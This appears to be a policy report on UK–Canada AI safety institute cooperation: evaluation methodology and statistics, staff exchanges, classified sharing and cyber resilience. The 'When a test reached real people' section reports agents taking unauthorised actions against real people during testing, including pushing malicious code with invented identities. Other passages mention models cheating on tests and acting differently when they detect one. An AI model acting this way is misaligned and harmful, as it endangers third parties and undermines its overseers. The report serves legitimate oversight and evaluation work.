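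In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Companies do not have to show it new models before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment of a model is worse than their own.

The hardest case is when the institute and a developer disagree about a model's risks. If the institute finds that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the developer thinks the risk is small, the institute can argue with the developer or warn ministers. If it publishes its findings, it may give criminals useful information and lose access to the company's next model. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any power to stop a release and the lack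 of mandatory incident reporting.

Critics disagree about who should fill these gaps. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the institute an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues for compulsory testing before release, based on principles that most frontier companies accepted voluntarily in Seoul in 2024. Ritchie's proposal would place fewer new demands on companies, since most have already agreed in principle to much of what the law would require.

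One argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that, as the committee accepts, voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff have made the institute's work possible. A law can require a company to provide a model, but it is less effective at getting the company's engineers to explain an odd result, lend an unfinished tool or admit that a safeguard worries them. If the officials they spoke to could later fine the company, its lawyers would have good reason to limit what the engineers said. Companies may have opened their internal monitors to the institute because it could not punish them for what it found.

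This argument is stronger because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but it could not easily force a company in California to let British officials into its systems while the model was still in development. A company that disliked the conditions might launch late in Britain or give the institute only the minimum required.

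The record of cooperation does not show how companies would behave in a serious dispute, when an adverse finding might cost one of them billions. It comes mostly from companies that chose to take part, and from tests whose results they could accept. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, reminded Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the AI companies were also worried and thought intervention was needed. If so, some developers might accept a legal duty, provided their competitors had to meet it too.

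The reply is a stronger argument against making the institute a regulator than against giving Britain any new powers. Parliament could keep the institute as a technical adviser and give another body the right to demand a model or halt a release when cooperation failed. Engineers would still have reason to be wary if the institute could pass on what they said, so the law would need rules on what it could share. Air accident investigators are a rough precedent, since they work separately from prosecutors so that pilots and engineers will talk to them.

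So far Burnham has asked companies to cooperate but has not compelled them. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for openness about risks, quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, and offered the institute's help with evaluations. The same announcement promises a law requiring essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. An AI developer whose model escaped from a test would have no equivalent duty to tell the institute.

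The Canadian institute has no power over developers either. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated high-impact AI systems, lapsed when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. The two institutes will therefore need the developer's agreement both for the British to test an unreleased model and for the Canadians to take part.

### Who gains from the exchange

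Britain's AI Security Institute does research as well as testing, so Britain would not be relying on Canada to supply research it lacked. According to the institute, it works on safeguards, alignment and ways of controlling AI systems, and its study of how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal *Science*. The governments' October statement presents Canadian research and British testing as complementary, which is partly true but makes the British institute's work sound narrower than it is.

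Canada's advantage is the number and quality of its academics, but most of them do not work for its institute. The roughly 70 new CIFAR chairs are for AI research in general, so many of their holders will never study safety. Britain can also reach Canadian researchers outside the partnership, as it has already done by funding LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, through the Alignment Project.

Even so, the directors' letter suggests where the two countries' strengths could fit together. Testers can show that a model misbehaves or detects signs of a test, but working out why and finding a remedy may take years. Universities are good at such slow problems, but they rarely have access to the newest models and may study faults that have already disappeared or become much worse. If British testers could tell Canadian researchers early enough what they were finding, the researchers could choose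 better problems.

Canada has more to gain at first. It could learn how Britain builds its tests, which mistakes to avoid and how to negotiate with a developer. Some of this is already public, since the UK institute gives away Inspect, its evaluation software. The rest is practical knowledge that would save a new team a lot of time.

Britain would get a second group able to check its results. Independent checks are valuable when a finding might delay a product or worry a prime minister, because the developer will look for flaws in the method. Canadian testers could also examine how safeguards work in French, since many Canadians use these models in that language. But Britain currently has better-equipped partners. Its institute published a joint assessment with the US centre in July 2026, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries in general, so Canada will have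 to compete for the institute's attention.

Britain can benefit from the exchange even if it gives more than it receives. A dangerous model can harm people in Britain no matter who failed to spot the danger, and a competent Canadian team would add to the small number of people able to test for it. But a few British specialists would have to spend time teaching that they could spend testing. They are more likely to think this worthwhile if Canada has permanent staff who can apply what they learn to the next model. If most of Canada's new C$50 million goes to university grants, there may be too few such staff to teach.

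## How the institutes can test models together

Two institutes can test a model together by running the same tasks, which lets each check the other's results, or by running different tasks, which lets them test more. The governments have not committed to either approach, and in their October statement they said only that they are "exploring" coordinated evaluations. Both institutes have taken part in tests organised by an international network, and the records of those tests give a good idea of what the two would have to agree on before they started.

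In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide covers tests that software can mark. It does not cover *agents*, which are models that use tools and take many steps on their own, though much of the advice applies to them too. To illustrate the guide's steps, suppose British and Canadian testers want to know how often a new model can break into small practice computer networks without human help.

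### Setting up the test

The testers first have to make sure they are testing the same model. A developer may update a model without changing its name, and a company that hosts someone else's model may run a compressed version to save money. The network warns that the same underlying model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts. It advises testers to record the version and the host, and to compare a few early results with published scores.

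They also have to agree whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Developers sometimes let the UK institute switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. If the British did this while the Canadians tested the public version with its filters on, both pass rates would be useful, but they would measure different things. The British rate would show how often the model was able to break in, while the Canadian rate would also depend on how often the filters blocked it.

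The testers next need to choose tasks and agree on what counts as a break-in. The tasks need to range in difficulty, because a model that passes nearly all or nearly none of them is hard to compare with other models. The testers also have to consider whether the answers were in the model's training data. Keeping tasks private reduces that risk, so an institute that shares its tasks with a partner makes them slightly less useful.

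The network also recommends dividing the tasks into three groups. Testers use a handful, perhaps two to five, to see how the model behaves. They use 70–80% to adjust their instructions and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score. Otherwise they risk tuning the test to the tasks they score it on, which the network's guide lists among the most common and consequential mistakes. With this split, an institute that wants 100 scored tasks needs about 330 to 500 in total. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, but two small teams would still save a lot of work by sharing the tasks they use for tuning.

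The hardest thing to agree on is probably how much help to give the model. Testers adjust the instructions, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do, which they call *elicitation*. They choose how many attempts it gets and how random its answers can be, a setting called *temperature*. They also limit how long it can work on a task by capping the number of *tokens*, the small pieces of text it reads and writes.

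The network advises testers always to mark answers in the same way, but how uniformly they should produce the answers depends on the purpose. If the British and Canadian institutes want to know the most the model can do, each should look for the instructions that suit the model best, because using the same clumsy prompt would lead both to underestimate it. If they want to find out whether their laboratories get the same result, they should keep everything the same.

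Marking is simple when a task has a definite answer. Testers can hide a string in the practice network and have software check whether the model found it. For written answers, testers often have a second language model mark them against detailed criteria. The network advises comparing this model's marks with those of human markers on a representative sample. Two institutes could also both mark the same 50 transcripts before the test, which would take little work and expose most disagreements about what counts as a pass.

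The institutes also need a rule for scoring repeated attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a network on one try out of ten. It passes the task if any success counts, but scores 10% if the testers average the attempts. Counting any success is the better rule when the testers want to know what a patient attacker could do, because such an attacker can keep trying.

Finally, the testers report the result with its margin of error and keep full logs of what the model did. They need the logs because a model can score well by cheating, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. It may also act differently when something in the task reveals that it is a test. The network considers it good practice for testers to write down their plan and have it approved before they start, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

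The institutes also have to decide how much of this to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote the network's contribution on the subject, *What information should AI evaluators share?* According to the UK institute's summary in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadians favour as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold information such as dangerous biological or cyber test data and successful ways around a model's safeguards.

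In November Canada made a firmer commitment. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The UK was not among the six countries that signed on 9 November, although the declaration remained open to others. The two institutes would therefore have to decide early whether Canada's commitment covered their joint results.

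### A gap of eight points

Suppose each institute now runs its own 100 independent tasks, and the model passes 62 of the British tasks and 54 of the Canadian ones. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the British are better at getting results out of the model or that the Canadians wrote harder tasks.

The usual measure of uncertainty in a pass rate is its *standard error*, roughly the amount by which the rate would vary if the testers drew a fresh set of similar tasks. For a pass rate p over n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 points, for the British result, and 5.0 points for the Canadian one. To get the standard error of the gap between two independent results, one squares the two errors, adds them and takes the square root:

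√(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 7.0 points

The gap of 8 points is only slightly larger than its standard error. If there were no real difference between the two set-ups, a gap at least this big would still turn up about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +22 points, so chance could explain the gap, but the true difference might also be slightly in the Canadians' favour or very large in the other direction.

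More tasks would help, but each institute would need about 300 for an 8-point gap to just pass the conventional test of statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, each would need about 600.

If the set-ups match, the institutes can pool their results instead. The model passed 116 of 200 tasks, or 58%, with a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval of about 51% to 65%. The interval was 52% to 72% for the British result alone and 44% to 64% for the Canadian one. Pooling cuts the margin from about 10 points either way to about 7. This gain is useful but modest, because halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Two teams working separately will also write tasks with different quirks, so the pooled result is less likely to depend on one team's habits, a benefit the margin doesn't reflect.

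All this assumes that the 200 tasks are a fair sample of one kind of problem and that both teams ran them in the same way. If the Canadians left the safeguards on and the model refused some tasks it could have completed, the 58% figure would be an average of two different quantities and would describe neither. The same problem would arise if the British allowed three attempts and the Canadians one, or if the two teams used different model versions, token limits or standards for a pass.

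Overlap between the two sets of tasks is a less visible problem. If both institutes used the same 40 tasks from a public collection, they would have only 160 distinct tasks rather than 200, and the formula would overstate the certainty of the result. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks shouldn't be counted as 200 independent tasks either. A difference in difficulty is less serious, because the testers can still report 58% if they explain that it applies to this particular mixture of tasks.

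The institutes could also run the same 100 tasks. If the model passed 50 of them in both laboratories, 12 only in the British one and 4 only in the Canadian one, the totals would again be 62 and 54. But the standard error of the gap would fall to about 4 points, because both teams' tasks would be equally difficult. The teams could also use their logs to investigate the 16 tasks on which their results differed. However, they would learn less about the model, because they would have tested it on half as many tasks. A sensible first project might use 30 shared tasks to check that the laboratories agree, and separate tasks for the rest.

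### What the network has tested

In the Seoul statement that led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the governments mentioned the "exchange or joint creation of evaluations". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

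Competent teams can easily get different results from the same test, as a pilot in late 2024 showed. The British, American and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, the same set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The standard errors were around half a percentage point, so chance could not explain the gap. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on the length of its reasoning. The corrected Singaporean score was 96.2%.

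The same teams also ran a reading test, and this time each team deliberately wrote its own instructions. Scores ranged from 73.3 for the British, who gave basic instructions, to 82.7 for the Americans, who spent extra time on theirs and had the model reason step by step. A reader without the notes could have mistaken these for the scores of two different models.

Canada did not run any of the pilot tests, but it joined both of the larger exercises that followed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether safeguards hold in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test of agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyber security. The network published the results of the agent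 exercise in July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver.

| | Safeguards across languages | Agents: fraud and leaks | Agents: cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Two open models, unnamed |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 tasks, ten attempts each |
| Average result | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | About 46% and 23% of tasks handled safely | 67.5% and 56.5% solved on the easier set; 10.5% and 8.2% on the harder |
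| Canada's part | Cantonese translation and marking | Farsi translation and marking | Help with the analysis |

The institutes ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods, and the figures deserve less weight than the lessons. In the fraud and leaks part, for example, each model attempted each task once in each language, so a difference of 2 percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

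The lesson most relevant to Britain and Canada was that a British and a Canadian marker could give the same answer opposite marks, even if both applied their own law correctly. One prompt in the language test was meant to check whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian markers pointed out that the request was harmless in Canada, where Eliot's copyright had expired at the start of 2016, fifty years after his death. In Britain, where the term is seventy years, it lasts until the end of 2035. The Canadian team advised the network to take local law and culture into account when choosing prompts.

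Automated judges also caused problems. Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common disagreement, the tested model gave a warning but still supplied the harmful information, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. Disagreement was greater for agents, at 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language. Some agents started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed them for starting, while some judges passed them because they had not finished. If the British and Canadian institutes used different judges, the marking alone could produce a gap of eight points between their results.

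The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows why a good safety score can be misleading. On tasks that tested for leaks of sensitive information, one model scored 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. Some of these tasks contained hidden instructions from a simulated attacker. The team found that models often failed to carry out harmful steps in Farsi because they could not use the tools properly, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A test that recorded only whether harm occurred would have missed this, so partners need to agree to record why a model did no harm.

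In the cyber security part, the British, Australian and European teams changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, even though one model hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder tasks. That model was repeating itself without making progress, and it kept doing so with the extra tokens. When the testers removed one of the agents' tools, the agents generally found another way to do the work but used far more tokens.

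Judging by the table, the choice of tasks had by far the largest effect. The testers used HiBayES, a statistical method from the UK institute, to separate that effect from the others. It estimates the effects of the tasks, the model and each setting at the same time. The British and Canadian institutes could use it to combine results from task sets of unequal difficulty, provided they had recorded the settings.

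Faulty tasks also distorted the scores. One task gave the agent the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, though a better model might have got past many of these faults. Seah and colleagues also report one result inconsistently. In their detailed results, the model they call E did worse at higher temperatures and the one they call F was hardly affected, but they swap the two in their closing list of findings. A partner with access to the logs could find out in minutes which version is correct.

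These exercises gave the Canadian institute experience in translation, marking and analysis. Other institutes did the main runs, and the named models had all been released. The two institutes have therefore worked on the same tests, but as far as the record shows, they have not run the same task separately and compared the results.

The two institutes would not need the whole network to test models together. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, describes a test that Korea and Singapore completed on their own, of whether agents can carry out multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute already lists joint testing with foreign counterparts among its government-directed projects. An open-weight model would be the easiest to start with.

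### When a test reached real people

The partners must also agree on how to keep a joint test under control. The UK institute learned in July 2026 how difficult this has become, while comparing two practice networks. Its staff ran seven models through a cyber security challenge 122 times in all. To see the most the models could do, they let the agents use the internet and, with the developers' agreement, turned off filters against misuse.

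In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The UK institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm, but the institute admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

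The testers had given the agents internet access, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate way to complete the challenge, which may have pushed the agents towards other methods. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound, so this was only part of the explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction that had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

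As a result, the institute's testers now have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. The institute is also building finer controls on what an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff will check that each task can be solved in the intended way, and will assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions.

The institute was not yet certain when the agent had realised its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. This is another reason to rely on technical barriers, since telling an agent to leave real people alone is of little use if it thinks they are part of the exercise. On 23 October the AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a further study of why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

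A new testing team has a lot to gain from hearing about such an incident quickly. The UK institute described its settings as common practice, so a Canadian team that had copied the best available methods in spring 2026 could have copied this weakness too. The institute had once judged the risk acceptable and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. The public report is unusually frank, but a partner would also want to know which alarms were useless, how much the new controls slow the work and what nearly went wrong in other tests. Near misses rarely get a public report, and the institute is now reviewing its past evaluations for them.

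The incident also affects how results from separate runs can be pooled. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left, so those runs were no longer independent. If the British and Canadian institutes tested the same model at the same time with open internet access, an agent in one country could affect the results in the other. Before a joint test, the institutes would need to agree on separate environments, who watches the agents overnight, and who can stop both tests and warn anyone affected.

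### Exchanging staff

Neither government appears to have announced a staff exchange or a coordinated evaluation between 13 October and early December 2026. Less than eight weeks is a short time to arrange either, and the institutes could begin a small project without announcing it.

Staff exchanges are worthwhile because testing takes a lot of judgment that nobody has written down. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can advise testers to read transcripts, but it takes practice to tell an agent that is stuck from one that is about to succeed, or to recognise a suspiciously high score. The network also leaves open which checks a team should put first when it cannot run them all. Someone who spent six months with the British testers would see them make that choice every week. The visitor would also see failed experiments, arguments over whether a result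 was firm enough to take to a minister, and how staff handle a developer that disputes a finding.

The pilot is modest evidence for this. All three teams had documented their settings, but they found the cause of the gap in the mathematics scores only after they shared code and went through the transcripts together. The teams met weekly and nobody moved abroad, so regular calls and shared logs may provide much of the benefit of a posting at far less cost. A posting adds most when the knowledge is about people and habits, or when the material cannot leave the building.

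The institutes could learn from each other. The Canadian researchers who explained the Farsi results knew the language and how models fail in it, and a British team could benefit from that expertise.

Security clearance is likely to be one obstacle, since a visitor working on cyber or biological weapons tests would probably need it. Vetting can take months, and the host may want its own checks even when the visitor already holds a clearance at home, so clearing someone for a six-month posting could take as long as the posting itself.

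Company confidentiality may be harder to deal with. Developers show the UK institute unreleased models and internal tools on the understanding that it controls who sees them. They might not extend that trust to a visitor who will return to another government, or to a university whose researchers work with a competitor. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. This rule works well for documents but is difficult to apply to a visiting colleague, who will overhear information of all three kinds. The institutes could keep visitors away from company projects, but visitors would learn the most from those projects.

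The institutes would also have to decide who pays a seconded employee's salary, whether a Canadian official in London gets help with rent, and what to do when two people doing the same job earn very different amounts. Good testers can find work at AI companies, so an institute that lends one out risks losing that person altogether.

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if the first exchanges lasted a few weeks and used mainly an open-weight model. The visitor wouldn't need a company's consent, might not need high-level clearance, and could go home with working code and results to reproduce. Canada would still have to find someone to send, most likely from the government's technical staff, since a professor with a CIFAR grant has students to supervise and courses to teach.

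## How sensitive information can be shared

Some of what the institutes learn would be dangerous to publish. A report on how a model broke into a water company's network could help someone else do the same. In the October statement, the governments say they will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting but do not describe a procedure. The channels are decades old, and their general rules are public.

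### Five Eyes and its rules

Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. The alliance has no headquarters to receive a report for all five countries, and most sharing happens directly between agencies that do similar work. The members' cyber security agencies exchange intelligence on threats and publish joint guidance, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy.

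A classified report from one AI institute to the other would probably pass through the two countries' cyber agencies, because neither institute belongs to an intelligence agency. Britain's cyber agency is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Canada's is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre), part of the Communications Security Establishment. Both centres give public advice to hospitals and businesses, although their parent organisations do most of their work in secret.

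Anyone who reads a classified document needs a *clearance*, which a government grants after checking their background. Vetting officers interview people who apply for regular access to Britain's most secret material, asking about their money, relationships and foreign contacts. Allies can accept each other's clearances. The reader must also need the information for their job, so a cleared Canadian analyst who works on shipping isn't entitled to read a British report on AI.

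Markings on a document show how secret it is and who may have it. Britain might mark a report for British readers only, for Canada, or for all the Five Eyes countries. Recipients have to keep it on approved computers and in approved rooms, which few university departments have. The two countries also use different classification levels. Canada has a Confidential level, which Britain has abolished, and separate "Protected" levels for information whose release could harm a person or company rather than the country. Officials therefore have to agree how Canada will treat, for example, a company's test results that Britain has marked Official-Sensitive.

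Under the rule of *originator control*, the country that produced the information decides who else may see it. If the UK gives Canada a report, Canadian officials may not pass it to France, or to a Canadian department outside the agreed readership, without British consent. The rule still applies if they copy one paragraph of it into their own report.

Governments take the confidentiality of shared intelligence very seriously. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told MI5 about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident in US custody. The Foreign Secretary had fought the release, arguing that allies would share less if a British court could publish their intelligence. Three years later Parliament restricted the courts' power to order the disclosure of such material.

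### From an AI company to the Canadian institute

Suppose an American company gives the UK institute access to a new model two weeks before its release. The testers find that the model can use an unpatched flaw to break into control software that water companies in Britain and Canada use. The governments have not published the procedure they would follow in such a case, so the steps below are an illustration based on the general rules.

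Something similar has happened in Britain. After the institute tested Claude Mythos, Narayan called it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. Officials from the Bank of England and the Treasury planned to meet the following week to discuss the threat to finance, so news of the danger spread quickly within Britain.

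The institute can find flaws in a model only if the company gives it access, and companies do not have to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but warn that this access has come under threat. The US government restricted it twice in 2026.

In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to SiliconANGLE, so the company switched the models off for everyone. British testers may have helped prompt the order. US officials had told Anthropic about a possible way round the models' safeguards, and SiliconANGLE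 linked this to the UK institute, whose head of adversarial testing had reported "substantial progress" towards one four days earlier. If that link is right, the institute's openness about a weakness helped to cut off its own access for a time, though it was running Mythos 5 in July.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models until the US government had tested them. An unnamed official told Politico this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the US had reversed the decision (cited in The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The next day the British government said the institute was evaluating the latest models,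 after work with developers and the US government. If the water company finding had depended on a model from late September, Britain might have learned of it weeks late.

If the model arrives, the institute would next tell the NCSC. Sharing should be easy because both are British public bodies. The most likely obstacle is the institute's agreement with the company. The terms of that agreement are not public, but they might let test results circulate within government while keeping the model's release date and unannounced features confidential. The company might also dispute the finding and ask for time to reply.

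Classification becomes a problem when the NCSC adds its own intelligence to what the testers found. Suppose its analysts have secret intelligence that a hostile state is probing the same control software. A report that combines this with the testers' discovery is far more useful to a minister, but it has to carry the classification of its most secret part, so some of those testers might be unable to read it.

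Next, the NCSC sends the report to the Cyber Centre in Ottawa, with which it routinely cooperates. Once the British have marked the report for release to Canada, the Cyber Centre can start warning water companies. Company confidentiality could still delay the report if the British had promised not to send the results abroad.

The US government would have an originator's right over a British test if American intelligence had gone into the report or the US centre had supplied some of the results, but not just because the model was American. The UK institute and the US centre already work together on assessments, so a report could quite possibly contain American material. British officials would then have to ask for American consent or remove that material. Even without a formal duty, they might be cautious because the US government has shown that it can cut off their supply of models.

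The last step, from the Cyber Centre to the Canadian institute, may be the hardest. If the British marked the report for Canada's cyber agency alone, the Cyber Centre would need their permission to pass it on. Staff at the National Research Council might have the right clearances, but many of the professors in the institute's research programme probably do not. The professors might get a single unclassified sentence saying that some new models can attack industrial control software, which is too little information to design a good test.

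The three handovers after the discovery would also take more than a week if each took two working days. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) has warned that attackers who use AI can sometimes leave defenders only hours to react, where they once had days or weeks.

Officials could avoid much of the delay by splitting the finding into parts before anyone classifies it. The software's maker and the water companies need to know about the flaw and how to fix it. The Canadian testers need the method, including the kind of task, the tools and the number of attempts. None of them needs the intelligence about the hostile state. One institute could send the method directly to the other in confidence. The October statement does not rule this out, since the governments reserve Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting.

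Canada's Cyber Centre also says it deals directly with AI companies and takes part in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use a powerful model to find software flaws before attackers do. Canadian cyber officials might therefore hear of a danger from Anthropic first, but they would still have to pass the information to the Canadian institute.

### The joint call of June 2026

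The alliance's cyber agencies have also addressed the public directly. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), dated 22 June 2026, is the joint call that the governments cite in the October statement. Its six signatories include Richard Horne of the NCSC and Rajiv Gupta of the Cyber Centre. Australia and New Zealand had one signatory each, and the United States had two, from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the only one of the six bodies outside a signals intelligence agency.

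The heads of the Five Eyes agencies warned that frontier models would probably exceed what industry expected and transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They said AI helps less skilled attackers and shortens the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack. They told company boards to treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and to plan assuming that some attacks would succeed.

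The agencies then listed five practical steps for organisations:

1. Connect fewer systems to the internet, and isolate those that do not need to be exposed.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer have support.
4. Limit who can reach critical systems, with strong login checks and regular reviews.
5. Rehearse the response to a breach, with the emphasis on containing it and recovering quickly.

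The agencies also urged defenders to use AI themselves, for example to find flaws earlier or spot unusual behaviour on a network. They acknowledged that none of the five steps was new. A hospital that had ignored the same advice for ten years might not have the money or staff to follow it now, and the agencies offered no funding.

They also gave no evidence for the timetable. They named no model, test result or attack, so readers had to trust their judgment that the change was months away. Events since have supported their warning, but an executive in June could not have told whether it rested on classified test results or on public news reports.

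Two days later the Cyber Centre gave Canadian organisations more detailed advice. It recommended using phishing-resistant login methods, collecting computer activity logs in one place, and separating key systems so that an attack on one does not spread. It also asked organisations to report suspected incidents early and pointed them to its National Cyber Threat Notification System, which sends alerts.

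### Lessons on resilience

The governments have separately promised to share lessons on domestic resilience. They can share much of this without a secret channel because both have announced their measures publicly.

Narayan (2026) set out Britain's plans in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the day before the renewal. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors at first. Narayan used this history to argue that government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he praised the UK institute. However, the comparison also shows a weakness of the institute, which has no legal right to enter AI companies as the inspectors could enter factories.

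He also said that capable models "are distributed openly", so no country can isolate itself. This is the best argument for resilience, because a British test can delay the release of one company's model but cannot remove a model that people around the world have already downloaded.

*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Narayan thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like Australia's recent healthcare breach. In Australia, OpenAI's agents had breached Medicare systems, and the prime minister complained that the company took far too long to disclose it. Australia belongs to Five Eyes, but membership is of little help while only employees of the company that caused an incident know about it.

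The measures published with the speech are at different stages. The most advanced are two pilots in which government teams used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in public systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The number is encouraging, but the government has not said how many of the flaws were serious. The NCSC and the UK institute are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

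Ministers said they would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report near misses, meaning incidents that could easily have caused harm. Canada would gain a lot from the results, because a near miss exposes the same weakness as a disaster with far less harm.

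The UK Government announced a Cyber Resilience Pledge for businesses together with a further £90 million to strengthen the defences of small and medium-sized firms. Firms that sign the pledge promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's early warning service and require their suppliers to hold a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, according to the UK Government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). The government lists the signatories online as examples of good practice. The scheme is voluntary, so the firms with the weakest defences may be the least likely to sign. Canadian officials could usefully ask which firms have joined and whether the Cyber Essentials requirement has reached small suppliers.

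On 29 September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security responded to reports of suspicious activity, possibly by AI agents, aimed at government websites. It said in its *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026) that there was no sign that anyone had compromised a government system, and that public websites routinely receive such traffic.

On 30 November the Canadian government said it had detected unauthorised activity inside its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using "AI-enabled tools". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) also says that other organisations in Canada and abroad had found similar incidents. On 1 December the defence minister, David McGuinty, confirmed that the attackers had stolen data.

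Officials had found one breach on 25 November, in the foreign ministry's online system for export permits. They shut the system down and restored it that Saturday. They also took several other websites offline, including one for military recruitment, according to an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, *Canada confirms gov't data stolen in cyberattack* (2026). McGuinty did not say whether the attackers took recruits' data, and the government has not identified the attackers. Canada's cyber agency was working with foreign partners on the investigation.

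Britain was dealing with its own attack that week. The Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down on 26 November, and they were still down on 1 December, although pension and welfare payments continued. Burnham told MPs that the attack was AI-enabled but did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). His office was more cautious, saying only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI.

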